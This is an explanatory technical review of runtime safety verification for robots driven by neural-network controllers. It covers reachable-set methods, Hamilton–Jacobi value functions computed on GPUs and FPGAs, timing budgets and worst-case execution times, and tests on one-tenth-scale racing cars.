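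Curved sets can reduce the remaining error. Polynomial zonotopes can have curved sides because they multiply the factors $\alpha_i$ with each other. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) replaces each nonlinear function with a polynomial and adds a bound on the difference. Most tools use Taylor polynomials, which are accurate near the centre of a set but can fail across a wide one. For $1/(1 + 25x^2)$ on the interval from −1 to 1, the Taylor bounds of degree 10 were 30 million times wider than the true range, while a Chebyshev polynomial, fitted to the whole interval, gave bounds 1.3 times as wide. The advantage is large for functions with sharp transitions, such as a smooth switch between two controllers. For sines and cosines it is only a constant factor, so the bicycle model would benefit little. The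 guarantee covers only the sampled times, so a robot would need extra bounds for the motion between them.

### Sets prepared at design time

Engineers commonly run tight methods for nonlinear systems offline, as *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) observes. Several methods store the offline result and combine it with the obstacles the robot detects while moving.

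Reachability-based trajectory design stores one set for a family of manoeuvres. Each manoeuvre has a few parameters $k$, such as a speed and a turning rate, and ends with braking. The set contains every pair of a position and a value of $k$ for which the robot might pass through that position, allowing for how far it may stray from the planned path. Online, the program uses the set to discard every $k$ that might bring the robot into an obstacle, then chooses the best one left. If it finds none in time, the robot carries out the braking at the end of its previous manoeuvre. Kousik, Holmes and Vasudevan applied the method to fast quadrotor flight in 2019.

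For example, a robot driving straight holds a speed $k$ for half a second, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and strays from its planned path by at most 10 centimetres. The farthest point it can reach is therefore $0.5k + k^2/8 + 0.1$ metres away. With a wall at 3 metres, the program can choose any speed up to 3.2 metres per second without running a simulation. If worn brakes deliver only 3 metres per second squared, the robot needs 3.3 metres to stop from that speed even if it follows its path perfectly, so it hits the wall. Evaluating the stored formula does not reveal that its braking value is out of date.

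FaSTrack (Fast and Safe Tracking) stores a bound on the distance between the robot and a planned point that moves by simpler rules. Engineers compute the bound by solving a game in which the point makes the allowed moves that are hardest to follow and the robot tries to stay close. For example, the point might move along a line at 1 metre per second and reverse instantly, while the robot can accelerate at 4 metres per second squared. After a reversal, the robot needs half a second to match the point's velocity, and their relative position changes by 50 centimetres in that time. If the robot was trailing the point by 25 centimetres, it ends up trailing by 25 centimetres in the new direction, so the smallest possible bound is 25 centimetres.

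Online, the planner widens every obstacle by the tracking-error bound and plans a path for the point alone. The robot looks up its command in a table computed with the game. An unverified neural network can supply the path as long as other software enforces the point's speed limit and keeps the path clear of the widened obstacles. The table is the most demanding part because engineers compute it on the same kind of grid as a backward reachable tube. A grid of 50 points along each of four variables takes 50 megabytes in double precision, and a fifth variable raises this to 2.5 gigabytes. Robots whose axes move independently can use several smaller tables.

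A funnel library stores a collection of manoeuvres, each with its own feedback controller and a funnel around its path. The funnel is typically an ellipsoid that changes along the path, $(x - x_0(t))^{\mathsf T} S(t)\, (x - x_0(t)) \le 1$, where $x_0(t)$ is the planned state and the matrix $S(t)$ sets the shape. A robot that starts inside the funnel's entrance stays inside the funnel under any disturbance within the assumed bounds. The program moves the stored funnels to the robot's current position, discards those that touch an obstacle or whose entrance does not contain the current state, and chooses among the rest. It can chain two manoeuvres if the end of one funnel fits inside the entrance of the next. For a robot with 12 state variables, a library of 40 manoeuvres with 50 ellipsoids each takes about 1.4 megabytes, not counting the controllers.

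These sets stay valid when new obstacles appear, because the program brings obstacles in online, but a change in the robot or the wind invalidates them. In the FaSTrack example, a wind that pushes the robot at up to 1 metre per second squared raises the bound from 25 to 33 centimetres, and a wind twice as strong raises it to 50. A robot that still uses the 33-centimetre table in the stronger wind can hit an obstacle that its planner considered clear. Recomputing the sets during operation may take too long. *PRREACH* reports average times of 8 to 53 seconds for computing a controller, depending on the hazard, and almost 400 seconds in the worst case, which involved wind. Its remedy for such cases is a controller computed offline. Engineers can also store sets for several wind strengths and select one based on the measured wind plus a margin, though this takes more memory.

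### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods using published cases where they exist.

| Method | State variables | Online cost | Memory | Tightness | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined boxes | 4 (racing car) | 25 ms budget, Jetson TX2 | 8 numbers per box | Improves with time, up to the wrapping limit | Yes, if the rate bounds are correct |
| Mixed monotone boxes | 10 (Llanes and colleagues, 2021) | 4.7–5.6 ms for 5 s of motion, Jetson Nano | 20 numbers per box | At best the same limit, unless new coordinates help | Only with bounds on integration and rounding errors |
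| Zonotopes | 12 (*Beyond Binary Controllability*) | About $n^2 p$ multiplications per step | Up to 34,057 generators per set before a strict cap | Exact for linear steps, then loses precision through reduction and linearisation | Yes, if the program adds every error as a set |
| Stored sets | Limited by the offline computation | Lookups and obstacle tests | Often megabytes | Fixed for the worst case assumed at design time | While the robot and wind stay within the assumed bounds |

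Refined boxes are hard to improve on for a slow car with a short reachtime, because their errors are already small and their soundness needs little extra work. Mixed monotone boxes suit robots with more state variables, especially if the engineers can find good coordinates for the trusted controller. Zonotopes justify their extra memory when the check must prove that a feedback fallback brings the robot back to a small region, the case in which boxes give the most false alarms. Stored sets leave the most processor time for other programs, but the robot must run a separate test to confirm that the brakes, load and wind still match the values assumed at design time.

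## Recomputing backward reachable sets on an onboard GPU

A robot that recomputes its backward reachable tube as it moves can avoid relying on stored assumptions about the wind or the brakes. The tube is the set of states from which the robot may be unable to avoid a collision, and the standard method for computing it is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. According to *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026), robots have usually relied on tubes that engineers computed beforehand, which typically took minutes to hours each. Weekly and Bayen's program solves small problems in milliseconds on a graphics processor (GPU).

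### The value function

The method starts from a function $\ell(x)$ that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in the unsafe set $\Lambda$. It is usually the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value function is the smallest $\ell$ that the robot will encounter within the horizon $T$ if it steers as well as possible and the disturbance is as bad as possible:

$$V(x,T) = \min_{\gamma}\, \max_{u(\cdot)}\, \min_{s \in [0,T]} \ell\big(\psi(x, u, \gamma[u], s)\big).$$

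The tube is the set where $V \le 0$, and its edge is the zero level of $V$.

If a car drives straight at a wall $p$ metres away at $v$ metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, it can stop with $V = p - v^2/8$ metres to spare. At 5 metres per second and 3.5 metres from the wall, $V$ is 37.5 centimetres.

Most robots have no such formula, so a program starts from $V = \ell$ at $T = 0$ and lengthens the horizon step by step using the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation:

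$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial T} = \min\{0, H\}, \qquad H = \max_{u \in U}\, \min_{d \in D}\, \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d).$$

$H$ is the fastest rate at which the robot can raise $V$ against the worst disturbance. Where $H$ is negative, the robot loses margin whatever it does, so $V$ falls as the horizon grows. For the braking car, $\nabla V \cdot f = -v - vu/4$, where $u$ is the acceleration. Full braking, $u = -4$, makes this zero, so the car keeps its margin. If the car holds a constant 5 metres per second, its margin shrinks by 5 metres every second.

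The escape command is the one that achieves the maximum in $H$. The robot can follow its neural network while $V$ is positive and switch to the escape command when $V$ approaches zero, so it needs no separately designed fallback. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Bajcsy, Bansal et al., 2019) applied this rule to a learned planner that steered a small wheeled robot from camera images, and the robot hit a chair when it ran without the rule.

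The override has to come before $V$ reaches zero because the program acts only once per control period. If the network accelerates the car at 4 metres per second squared for 50 milliseconds from 5 metres per second, $V$ drops by 51 centimetres. Overriding when $V$ is 51 centimetres works because full braking preserves any margin of zero or more.

Switching abruptly at a threshold can make the robot jerk back and forth. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, instead change the network's command as little as possible while requiring

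$$\min_{d \in D} \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d) + \kappa V(x) \ge 0.$$

With $\kappa = 2$ per second, the car may hold a speed of 5 metres per second when $V$ is 2.5 metres. At that speed, it must brake at 2.4 metres per second squared or more when $V$ is 1 metre, and fully when $V$ is zero.

### What the grid costs

The program stores $V$ at the points of a grid covering the state space and estimates $\nabla V$ at each point from its neighbours. A grid with $N$ points along each of $n$ axes has $N^n$ points, so 51 points per axis gives about 2,600 points for two state variables, 133,000 for three and 6.8 million for four.

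The time step also has to shrink with the grid spacing, because the calculation becomes unstable if changes in $V$ travel further than about one cell per step. Halving the grid spacing in four dimensions takes about 32 times the work, because there are 16 times as many points and twice as many steps.

### Milliseconds on an embedded GPU

Weekly and Bayen tested their solver on a desktop GPU, the Nvidia RTX 4000 Ada, and on a Jetson AGX Thor, an embedded computer that they capped at 120 watts. The 3D problem is a standard pursuit between two vehicles that each move at 5 metres per second and turn at up to one radian per second. Its state is their relative position and heading, and the unsafe set contains every state in which the vehicles are less than 5 metres apart. The 4D problem is also a pursuit between two vehicles.

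| Problem | Points per axis | Grid points | Jetson AGX Thor | Desktop GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D pursuit | 41 | 69,000 | 15.1 ms | 4.95 ms |
| 3D pursuit | 51 | 133,000 | 28.9 ms | 8.91 ms |
| 3D pursuit | 101 | 1.03 million | 355 ms | 102 ms |
| 4D pursuit | 31 | 0.92 million | 53.9 ms | 16.4 ms |
| 4D pursuit | 51 | 6.8 million | not reported | 222 ms |

Much of the speed comes from avoiding memory traffic. The whole grid fits in the GPU's cache at these sizes, and the program does nearly all the work of a stage in one pass over the grid. Using single precision also made the program 21 to 33 times faster than its double-precision version on the desktop GPU. With both in single precision on that GPU, the program was 5.9 to 17.5 times faster than the widely used library hj_reachability.

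On the Thor, only the coarsest 3D problem fits the racing car's budget of 25 milliseconds. The car's own model has four state variables, and the 4D problem takes slightly longer than the car's whole control period. However, a robot can look up $V$ and the escape command in the latest finished grid while the GPU computes the next one, so it does not have to solve the equation in every period. A car at 5 metres per second travels 27 centimetres during a 53.9-millisecond solve, so the designer has to allow for obstacles that the finished grid does not yet include.

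Weekly and Bayen also ran the solver in a closed loop, but only in simulation. Six quadcopters defended a 20-by-20-kilometre region against three wildfires in shifting wind, and the solver computed which drone could reach each place first. Each update took 9.69 milliseconds on the Thor. The problem has two state variables, and the simulation used a simpler numerical scheme than the pursuit problems. The solver chose where to send the drones, but it did not override unsafe commands. The 31-watt power figure in the paper's conclusion also comes from this simulation, so it does not show how much power continuous 3D or 4D solves would take. Weekly and Bayen leave testing the solver as a safety filter to future work.

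### What "certified" means on a finite grid

Weekly and Bayen describe the tubes as "certified". The numerical scheme converges, so the computed tube approaches the true one as the grid gets finer. But this does not show how close the tube is at 31 points per axis, or whether it is too large or too small. If a computed backward tube is too small, the check returns "safe" for a state from which the robot can't escape. The box methods, by contrast, produce boxes that contain the true set at every step size.

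The error can be large for a small obstacle. Suppose a 4D grid with 31 points per axis covers an area 10 metres wide, so neighbouring points are 33 centimetres apart. If a cone with a radius of 8 centimetres stands in the middle of a cell, the nearest grid points are about 16 centimetres from its edge. Then $\ell$ is positive at every grid point, and the program would probably find no unsafe states. The designer has to widen the modelled cone until it covers at least one grid point.

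The comparison with hj_reachability shows that details of the scheme matter too. In the 3D problem with 51 points per axis, the two tubes differed by four cells out of about 11,200. In the 4D problem, Weekly and Bayen's tube was 7.1 to 7.5% smaller with default settings, and they found two causes:

- Both programs add artificial smoothing to keep the calculation stable. hj_reachability sets its strength from one bound for the whole grid, while the new solver uses the local slope of $V$, which gives less smoothing. Using the single bound enlarged the new solver's tube by 2.1 to 2.3%.
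- Points at the edge of the grid lack neighbours on one side, so a program has to make up the missing values. The new solver continues $V$ in a straight line, while hj_reachability continues it away from zero. Switching hj_reachability to the straight line shrank its tube by 5.6%. The choice matters here because the 4D unsafe region touches the edge of the grid.

With both settings matched, the tubes agreed to within 0.6% at 31 points per axis and 0.3% at 51. This is good evidence that the new program implements the scheme correctly. It does not show that either tube contains the true one, because two programs that correctly implement the same scheme would make the same errors.

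A user can compensate by overriding earlier. If the computed $V$ is never more than $\varepsilon$ above the true value, the set where the computed $V$ is at most $\varepsilon$ contains the whole true tube. Weekly and Bayen give no such bound, and the 7% difference in volume doesn't provide one because it does not show how far the edge moved at its worst point. The largest difference in $V$ between the two programs is more useful. In the 4D problem it was about 0.35, and $V$ spans about 2.6. Covering that difference would mean overriding at 0.35, about 13% of the range, and the true error could still be larger. A designer could also solve typical cases offline on much finer grids and use the largest difference found near the edge of the tube, plus an allowance, though this would only test the margin and not prove that it is sufficient.

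Other margins must be added to $\varepsilon$. Lin and colleagues point out that the standard method assumes the controller knows the exact state. If the braking car is 20 centimetres closer to the wall than measured, and its speed is 5.2 metres per second instead of the measured 5, $V$ is too high by about 46 centimetres. With the 51 centimetres for the control period, the override has to start when $V$ is almost a metre, before any allowance for the grid.

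### Predictable timing on an FPGA

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a specific computation. In *Real-Time Formal Verification of Autonomous Systems With An FPGA* (2020), Bui, Lu and colleagues used one to solve a 4D car model on a grid of 60 × 60 × 20 × 36 points in 0.176 seconds, compared with about 3 seconds for an optimised program on a 16-thread desktop processor.

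The chip has four processing units that each finish one grid point per clock cycle, at 250 million cycles a second. Processing 2.6 million points over 67 time steps therefore takes about 0.174 seconds, which is nearly all of the running time. Filling the memory buffers probably accounts for most of the remainder. The running time was the same for all three obstacle layouts, while the desktop program's time varied. Rounding was not a problem, since the chip's results differed from the desktop program's by less than two millionths.

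The 67 steps cover a horizon of only half a second. The model car can brake at 1.5 metres per second squared and has a turning radius of 1.7 metres. If it is one metre from a wall and heading straight for it at 2 metres per second, it cannot avoid a crash, but braking can delay the crash beyond half a second. The computed tube therefore excludes that state. A two-second horizon would include it but would take about 0.7 seconds to solve.

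Bui and colleagues also tested the tubes on a small car in a 4-by-6-metre room, where a person tried to steer it into cones. The FPGA was in a cloud data centre, so they computed the tubes beforehand and imitated an onboard chip by loading each one at least 200 milliseconds after the cones changed. The car overrode the driver when $V$ fell below 0.15. To allow for the model's errors, they also modelled each cone with a radius of 75 centimetres instead of 8. Because this margin is so wide, the test provides little evidence about the accuracy of the tubes.

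### Updating only what has changed

When one obstacle appears, most of the old value function is still nearly correct, so a warm start uses the old function as the starting point instead of $\ell$. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) proves that the resulting tube never leaves out an unsafe state, though it may include some safe ones. In the paper's examples, warm starting was only 1.6 times faster than a standard solve.

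Updating only the grid points near the change saves much more time than a warm start. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated a car with three state variables and a camera, using a MATLAB program on a desktop computer. With one of their planners, a full solve took 45.7 seconds on average, a warm start took 26.3 seconds, and a local update took 0.6 seconds. The local method wrongly excluded about 0.5% of the states.

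Their robot treats everything it has not yet seen as an obstacle. New measurements can therefore only enlarge the safe region, and an old tube stays valid until the next one is ready. A late update makes the robot overcautious but not unsafe, as long as the obstacles do not move and the sensor readings are correct.

A new obstacle or stronger wind has the opposite effect and makes states unsafe that the old tube left out. Tonkens and colleagues handle this in two phases. The program first allows $V$ only to decrease, until the robot can stay inside the remaining safe region indefinitely, and then lets the region grow again. In the first phase, every update reduces the number of states that the program wrongly treats as safe, but the robot may already be in one of them, so Tonkens and colleagues do not guarantee safety during such a change.

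How long this lasts depends on the update rate. Their program updated grids with up to four state variables two to five times a second on a desktop GPU, and each update extended the horizon by 0.1 seconds. A car that needs 1.25 seconds to stop would need about 13 updates before $V$ fully reflected a new wall. At five updates a second, that takes 2.6 seconds, and a car moving at 5 metres per second travels 13 metres in that time.

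Another of their methods, HJ-Patch, repairs only the points near the edge of the safe region. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) reports speed-ups of 10 to 100 times in simulation. In a later simulation by Tonkens and colleagues, HJ-Patch ran on an ordinary processor as a ground robot discovered obstacles along its way. The robot avoided collisions in nine of ten runs. In the tenth, the new value function reached the safety filter late, which may explain the crash.

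### Learned value functions

A neural network can replace the grid. DeepReach (Bansal and Tomlin, 2021) trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at sampled states, so memory no longer grows as $N^n$ and the robot only has to evaluate the network. Later versions also take the wind or the obstacles as inputs, so the robot can update the tube without solving the equation again.

The difficulty is that a network can satisfy the equation at almost every state and still be wrong. Suppose a robot that cannot stop moves towards a doorway at 1 metre per second and can slide sideways at up to 1 metre per second. The doorway is 20 centimetres narrower than the robot. If the robot is $D$ metres away and $y$ metres off centre, the best clearance it can have on arrival satisfies $\partial V / \partial D = |\partial V / \partial y|$. The correct solution is $-0.1$ wherever the robot has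 time to centre itself, because it does not fit through. But the function

$$W = -0.1 - |y| + D$$

has the same values at the doorway and satisfies the equation everywhere except on the centre line $y = 0$, where it has a kink. One metre away on that line, $W$ is $0.9$, so a check that used it would return "safe". Training would hardly penalise the error, since randomly sampled states almost never lie exactly on the line. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) describes the general problem: when a network fits the equation except at such kinks, the error is on the optimistic side.

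Some follow-up work on DeepReach corrects the learned tube with probabilistic methods, so the corrected tube may still miss an unsafe state. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) instead proves a bound on how far the network violates the equation anywhere in the region of interest. From this bound it derives one set that contains the true tube and another that lies inside it. A robot that avoids the larger set also avoids the true tube, which a grid solver at a fixed resolution can't guarantee. The proof covers only the robot model and conditions for which engineers trained and checked the network.

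## Finishing before the deadline

The small racing car has 50 milliseconds between commands. The reachability check shares this time with the programs that read the sensors, run the network and send commands to the motors. The designer has to decide how long the check may run and what the car does if the check hasn't finished when the next command is due.

### Dividing up the control period

A time budget for the car might allow 8 milliseconds for locating it, 10 for the network, 25 for the check and 2 for sending the command, with 5 in reserve. Only the figure for the check comes from Musau and colleagues. Their program received position estimates 40 times a second and camera images 20 times a second, so when a period began, the position data could be 25 milliseconds old and the images 50. The image network needed so much of the Jetson's processing power that Musau and colleagues ran the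 learned controllers on a separate computer. Their timings therefore do not show how the check performs when it shares a chip with a network, and a car with everything on one board would probably need a larger reserve.

A designer can also shorten the check to give the sensors more time. Gupta, Choton and Prabhakar's *Safety Verification of Closed-loop Control System with Anytime Perception* studies sensors that measure more precisely when they have more time. In one of its models, the error is $c/\tau$ after $\tau$ seconds. If $c$ is 0.3 millimetre-seconds, the error is 3 centimetres after 10 milliseconds of sensing and 1 centimetre after 30 milliseconds.

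Suppose the check gives up 20 of its 25 milliseconds for this, and its first pass, with ten boxes, takes 0.1 milliseconds. In the earlier example of a robot driving towards a wall, the check would still complete five passes, and its final boxes would extend 0.6 millimetres too far instead of 0.16. The robot would know its position 2 centimetres more precisely, which is much more than the 0.44 millimetres lost in the boxes.

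Gupta and colleagues also let the controller shorten the interval between updates as the robot approaches the unsafe set. The robot then reacts sooner near an obstacle, but its measurements are least precise there. Their fast version of the safety analysis assumes, at every step, the error for the shortest possible interval.

### Starting from where the robot will be

The time the check takes adds to the measurement delay. The program therefore has to use the measured state and the commands already sent to predict the state when the new command will take effect.

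The braking car shows why the check should start from the position the car is predicted to reach when the answer arrives. The car drives at 5 metres per second, can brake at 4 metres per second squared and is 3.5 metres from a wall when the sensors measure its position. The answer arrives one period later. A check that starts from the measured position adds 25 centimetres for one period of the network's command to 3.125 metres of braking, and it passes. But the car has already travelled 25 centimetres under the old command, and it travels another 25 under the new one. If the next check fails, the car begins to brake 3 metres from the wall and hits it at 1 metre per second. A check that starts from the predicted position counts both 25-centimetre distances, so it finds that the car needs 3.625 metres and fails the first time. The car then runs its stored braking manoeuvre from 3.25 metres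 and stops 12.5 centimetres short of the wall.

The program should also send the command at a fixed time, such as the end of the period, even if the check finishes early. Otherwise the command changes at a different time each period, and the reachable set has to cover every possible time.

### When to start another pass

Each pass of the refinement loop takes about twice as long as the one before, so the program should start another pass only if the remaining time is at least twice the duration of the last pass.

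If the first pass takes 0.1 milliseconds and the budget is 25 milliseconds, the seventh pass takes 6.4 milliseconds and ends at 12.7. The eighth would take 12.8 milliseconds and end at 25.5, so the program stops after the seventh with almost half its budget unused. If the first pass had taken 0.098 milliseconds, the eighth would have ended at 24.99, just within the budget.

For the racing car, the unused time hardly matters, because an eighth pass would remove less than a tenth of a millimetre in the wall example. It matters more on a slower chip. If the first pass takes 9 milliseconds, the second does not fit, and the program is left with ten boxes that extend a centimetre too far, unless it uses the remaining 16 milliseconds for a pass with 17 boxes, which would reduce the excess to 6 millimetres.

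On the Jetson, the average check took about 5 milliseconds with a 10-millisecond budget and about 10 milliseconds with a 25-millisecond budget. Musau and colleagues attribute the low averages to the smallest permitted step, which they say the program consistently reached because it found so many commands unsafe. But if that limit had ended every check, the larger budget would not have doubled the average time, so the stopping rule probably accounts for part of the unused time.

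The rule can also underestimate the next pass's time, because the program abandons a pass at the first box that touches an obstacle. Suppose a cone stands a quarter of the way along the predicted path and the first eight passes all stop there. They take 6.4 milliseconds together, and the rule predicts another 6.4 for the ninth. If the ninth pass clears the cone, it runs to the end of the path and takes 25.6 milliseconds, so the check ends 7 milliseconds late. The program can avoid this by predicting each pass's time as the number of boxes in a full pass multiplied by the measured time per box.

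Musau and colleagues pad their estimate of how long the next pass will take, but their program finishes any pass it starts, even past the deadline. They accept these occasional overruns in exchange for more refinement. The alternative is to check the clock after every box and return "unsafe" at the deadline unless an earlier pass has already succeeded.

### Average, longest observed and proven times

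The average check time shows how much work the processor does but is a poor guide to whether every check meets the deadline. In runs with the image network at 1 metre per second and a budget of 25 milliseconds, the average check took 9.4 milliseconds. The longest check in each run averaged 31.6 milliseconds over five runs, with a standard deviation of 17.8. Those figures would fit four runs whose longest check took about 24 milliseconds and one whose longest took about 63, which is longer than the control period.

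The longest observed time is only a lower limit on the longest possible time, since another check may take longer. A worst-case execution time (WCET) is a proven upper bound on the running time of a particular program on a particular processor. To derive one, engineers need limits on how many times each loop can run and how long each instruction can take.

The loops in face-lifting have such limits because Bak and colleagues bound both the number of steps in a pass and the number of times the program rebuilds a neighbourhood. For example, if the first estimate of a face's speed is 0.1 metres per second and no speed exceeds 10, the estimate can double at most six times.

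The duration of an instruction is harder to bound on a fast processor, partly because of caches, pipelines and branch prediction (Wilhelm, 2008). The processor can read a number from the cache in a few clock cycles, but fetching it from main memory can take a hundred or more. Whether the number is in the cache depends on what the processor did before.

The racing car also runs Linux and the Robot Operating System (ROS), a set of libraries through which separate programs on a robot exchange messages. Linux can suspend the check at almost any time to run another program, which may replace the check's data in the cache. Bounding the check's running time would therefore require bounds for all the other programs and for the kernel. Musau and colleagues consider this prohibitively difficult because ROS is dynamic and distributed, and they report the longest observed time as a rough substitute.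 A real-time operating system would let the designer give the check a high priority, but a proof that it meets its deadline would still need a WCET for the check and for anything that can interrupt it.

### Choosing the precision in advance

In a two-page report on work in progress, Lübke and Schupp describe a reachability algorithm whose loop has a proven maximum number of iterations. They show that a single factor sets both this maximum and the precision. The program can therefore check the time left before the deadline, choose a precision whose worst-case execution time (WCET) fits, and compute the reachable set at that precision.

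Planning a single pass from a proven bound on the time per box avoids the halving loop's repeated passes, but the bound is usually well above the typical time. Suppose a box typically takes 0.01 milliseconds and the proven bound is 0.02. In 25 milliseconds, the program can plan a single pass of 1,250 boxes, while the halving loop ends with a pass of 640. If the bound is four times the typical time, the single pass has only 625 boxes, slightly fewer than the loop's last pass. The halving loop also returns "safe" after a fraction of a millisecond when the path is clear, whereas a single fine pass always takes its full time.

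The smallest WCET that Lübke and Schupp obtained on an Infineon XMC4500, a 120-megahertz microcontroller, is 32.861 milliseconds. This exceeds the racing car's 25-millisecond budget, but it would fit into the car's 50-millisecond period if everything else took less than 17 milliseconds. There would be little room for more precision, since doubling the WCET would exceed the period.

*Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (2016) also ported face-lifting to AVR microcontrollers, which are slower still. Typical AVR chips are 8-bit, run at 16 to 20 megahertz, and do floating-point arithmetic in software. If a box needs 500 floating-point operations of about 100 cycles each, it takes about 3 milliseconds at 16 megahertz, and a pass of ten boxes takes about 31 milliseconds. Such a chip therefore has time for only a coarse check of a small model in each period.

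The simplicity of these chips helps with timing. They have no data cache, so the same sequence of instructions takes the same number of cycles unless something interrupts it. A designer can remove most interruptions by reserving the chip for the check and running it without an operating system.

### Traffic that changes the workload

On a road, the amount of computation also depends on how many other vehicles and people are nearby. Gruber and Althoff note in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* that this number can vary from a few to more than 100 at a busy urban intersection. Leaving some of them out would save time but make the check unsound, so Gruber and Althoff start with a crude prediction for each road user and refine it only if necessary.

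The program uses three models of how another vehicle may move. The simplest allows infinite acceleration up to a maximum speed, so the vehicle can be anywhere within a circle. At 50 kilometres per hour, the circle's radius is 24 metres after 1.7 seconds. The second model limits the acceleration, and the third also assumes that the vehicle follows its lane. The vehicle stays inside the area each model predicts as long as that model's assumptions hold, so if they all hold, it also stays inside the area common to all three. The program starts with the model that takes the least computation and tests for a collision after each one. For a vehicle 60 metres away, the circle is enough if the robot car drives at the same speed, because the two cannot meet within 1.7 seconds.

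The program also reuses earlier predictions. A prediction of where a vehicle could be between 0.5 and 0.6 seconds from now still holds 0.1 seconds later, when that interval is 0.4 to 0.5 seconds away, so only the last 0.1 seconds of the horizon need a new prediction. If the other vehicle breaks an assumption, for example by exceeding the assumed speed limit, the program has to relax the assumption, discard the old predictions and start again. The check is therefore likely to take longest when another driver does something unexpected.

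In a simulated intersection with three other vehicles, the method took 12 milliseconds on one thread of a laptop processor, an Intel i7-7820HQ. The standard method, which evaluates every model for every interval, took 7.9 times as long, or about 95 milliseconds, in a scenario with time steps of 100. Two of the vehicles needed only the circle, but the third needed all three models, which reduced the speedup. In a lane change on a motorway with two other vehicles, the method never needed the lane-following model, and the check took 3 milliseconds, 47 times faster than the standard method.

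These times are averages over ten runs, not upper bounds. Gruber and Althoff also stopped the program as soon as it had verified the plan, to measure how fast it could be. In normal use, it would keep refining the predictions for later reuse. Without that refinement, the next checks would start from cruder sets.

### Reachable sets that set the deadline

Reachability can also determine how long a robot may run without supervision. *Safety and Security of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abdi Taghi Abad, 2019) considers an attacker who has taken over all the software on a controller. The hardware regularly restarts the computer and loads a clean copy of the software from read-only storage. The clean software then has a short interval to check the robot's state before the attacker can return. In that time, it also uses a model of the plant to compute when the next restart must happen so that the attacker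 cannot damage the robot in between.

For the braking car, let $V$ be the distance it would have to spare if it braked fully now. An attacker who accelerates at 4 metres per second squared for $\tau$ seconds from speed $v$ reduces this margin by $2v\tau + 4\tau^2$. If the car drives at 1 metre per second with a margin of 10 metres, the margin lasts 1.35 seconds. If a restart takes half a second, and the car keeps following the attacker's last command during the restart, the restart must begin within 0.85 seconds. At 5 metres per second with the same margin, it must begin within 0.27 seconds. At that speed, a margin of 3 metres would run out before the restart finished, so the trusted software has to slow the car before it lets any other program take control.

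An imprecise reachable set shortens the permitted interval, so the robot restarts more often and the network has less time to control it. The program can verify a short interval first and try longer ones while time remains, since every interval it has verified is safe to use. The timer that triggers the restart must be inaccessible to the attacker. Restarting is too slow for some robots, so Abdi Taghi Abad proposes running their trusted code in a protected area of the processor instead, such as ARM's TrustZone.

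Restarts can also recover a robot from ordinary software faults. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes a design meant to be safe without relying on a correct real-time operating system. After a restart, the computer has to rerun every critical task the fault interrupted and still meet the deadlines. If the critical tasks take 10 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond period and the fault occurs just before they finish, the restart can take at most 30 milliseconds. A small microcontroller can start that quickly, but a computer running Linux usually needs seconds.

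If tasks can interrupt one another, a single restart may destroy the progress of several half-finished tasks. If they cannot, a restart destroys the progress of at most one, but an urgent task may have to wait for a long one to finish.

### What a late check must do

If no pass has succeeded by the deadline, the robot must run its stored fallback, as it does after any failed check. Sending the network's command anyway would mean acting without a proof in the situations that take longest to check. Gruber and Althoff follow the same policy, using a verified manoeuvre such as stopping or dropping back behind another vehicle. The program must also discard a "safe" answer that arrives after the deadline, because it assumed the new command would start at a time that has already passed.

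Switching to the fallback controller whenever a check is late can take control away from the network for a large share of the time. Musau and colleagues return control to the network only after 25 control periods (1.25 seconds) of safe behaviour. They report that fewer than 2% of checks missed their time budget on average. If 1% of checks were late and each triggered the fallback, the fallback would be in control for more than a fifth of the time, even if all the network's commands were safe.

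A designer can reduce this loss by checking two periods of the network's command followed by the fallback. If the next check is late, the robot continues for the second period, which the earlier check already covered, and begins the fallback only if the following check is also late. At 5 metres per second, this requires 25 centimetres more free track. If 1% of checks were late, independently of one another, two in a row would be late about once every eight minutes. In practice this would probably happen more often, because a busy processor tends to stay busy for longer than one period.

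The program that runs the check cannot be responsible for noticing that it is late, since it may have stopped running. A separate timer has to start the fallback when no approval arrives. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) warn in *The System-Level Simplex Architecture for Improved Real-Time Embedded System Safety* that even verified application-level protection leaves a robot exposed to errors in the operating system, the middleware and the processor. If the timer and the fallback run on the same Linux system as the neural network, a crash can stop all of them while the motors continue with the last command. A small second microcontroller can store the braking manoeuvre and start it when the main computer fails to send an approval in time.

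## Tests on one-tenth-scale cars

In 2022, Musau and colleagues published a conference paper and a longer journal article on their reachability check for a one-tenth-scale racing car. Both use the same car, 20 commands a second, a one-second reachtime and an unverified fallback. They also share some measurements, so they are best read as one programme of tests. The conference paper covers learned controllers driving alone on a track, and the journal article adds other cars and model uncertainty.

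### Simulated runs among traffic cones

For the conference paper, Musau and colleagues tested four learned controllers, which set only the steering. A camera network and a laser network learned to imitate a program that keeps the car in the middle of the track. The other two learned by trial and error in simulation, with a reward for progress around the track. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) trained one of these, a network of the same shape as the laser network. Augmented Random Search (ARS) trained the other, a single matrix of weights that turns 271 laser distances into a steering angle. All four learned to drive at 1 metre per second without obstacles.

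The fallback steers towards the middle of the widest gap in the laser scan. Musau and colleagues chose it because it is simple and good at avoiding collisions.

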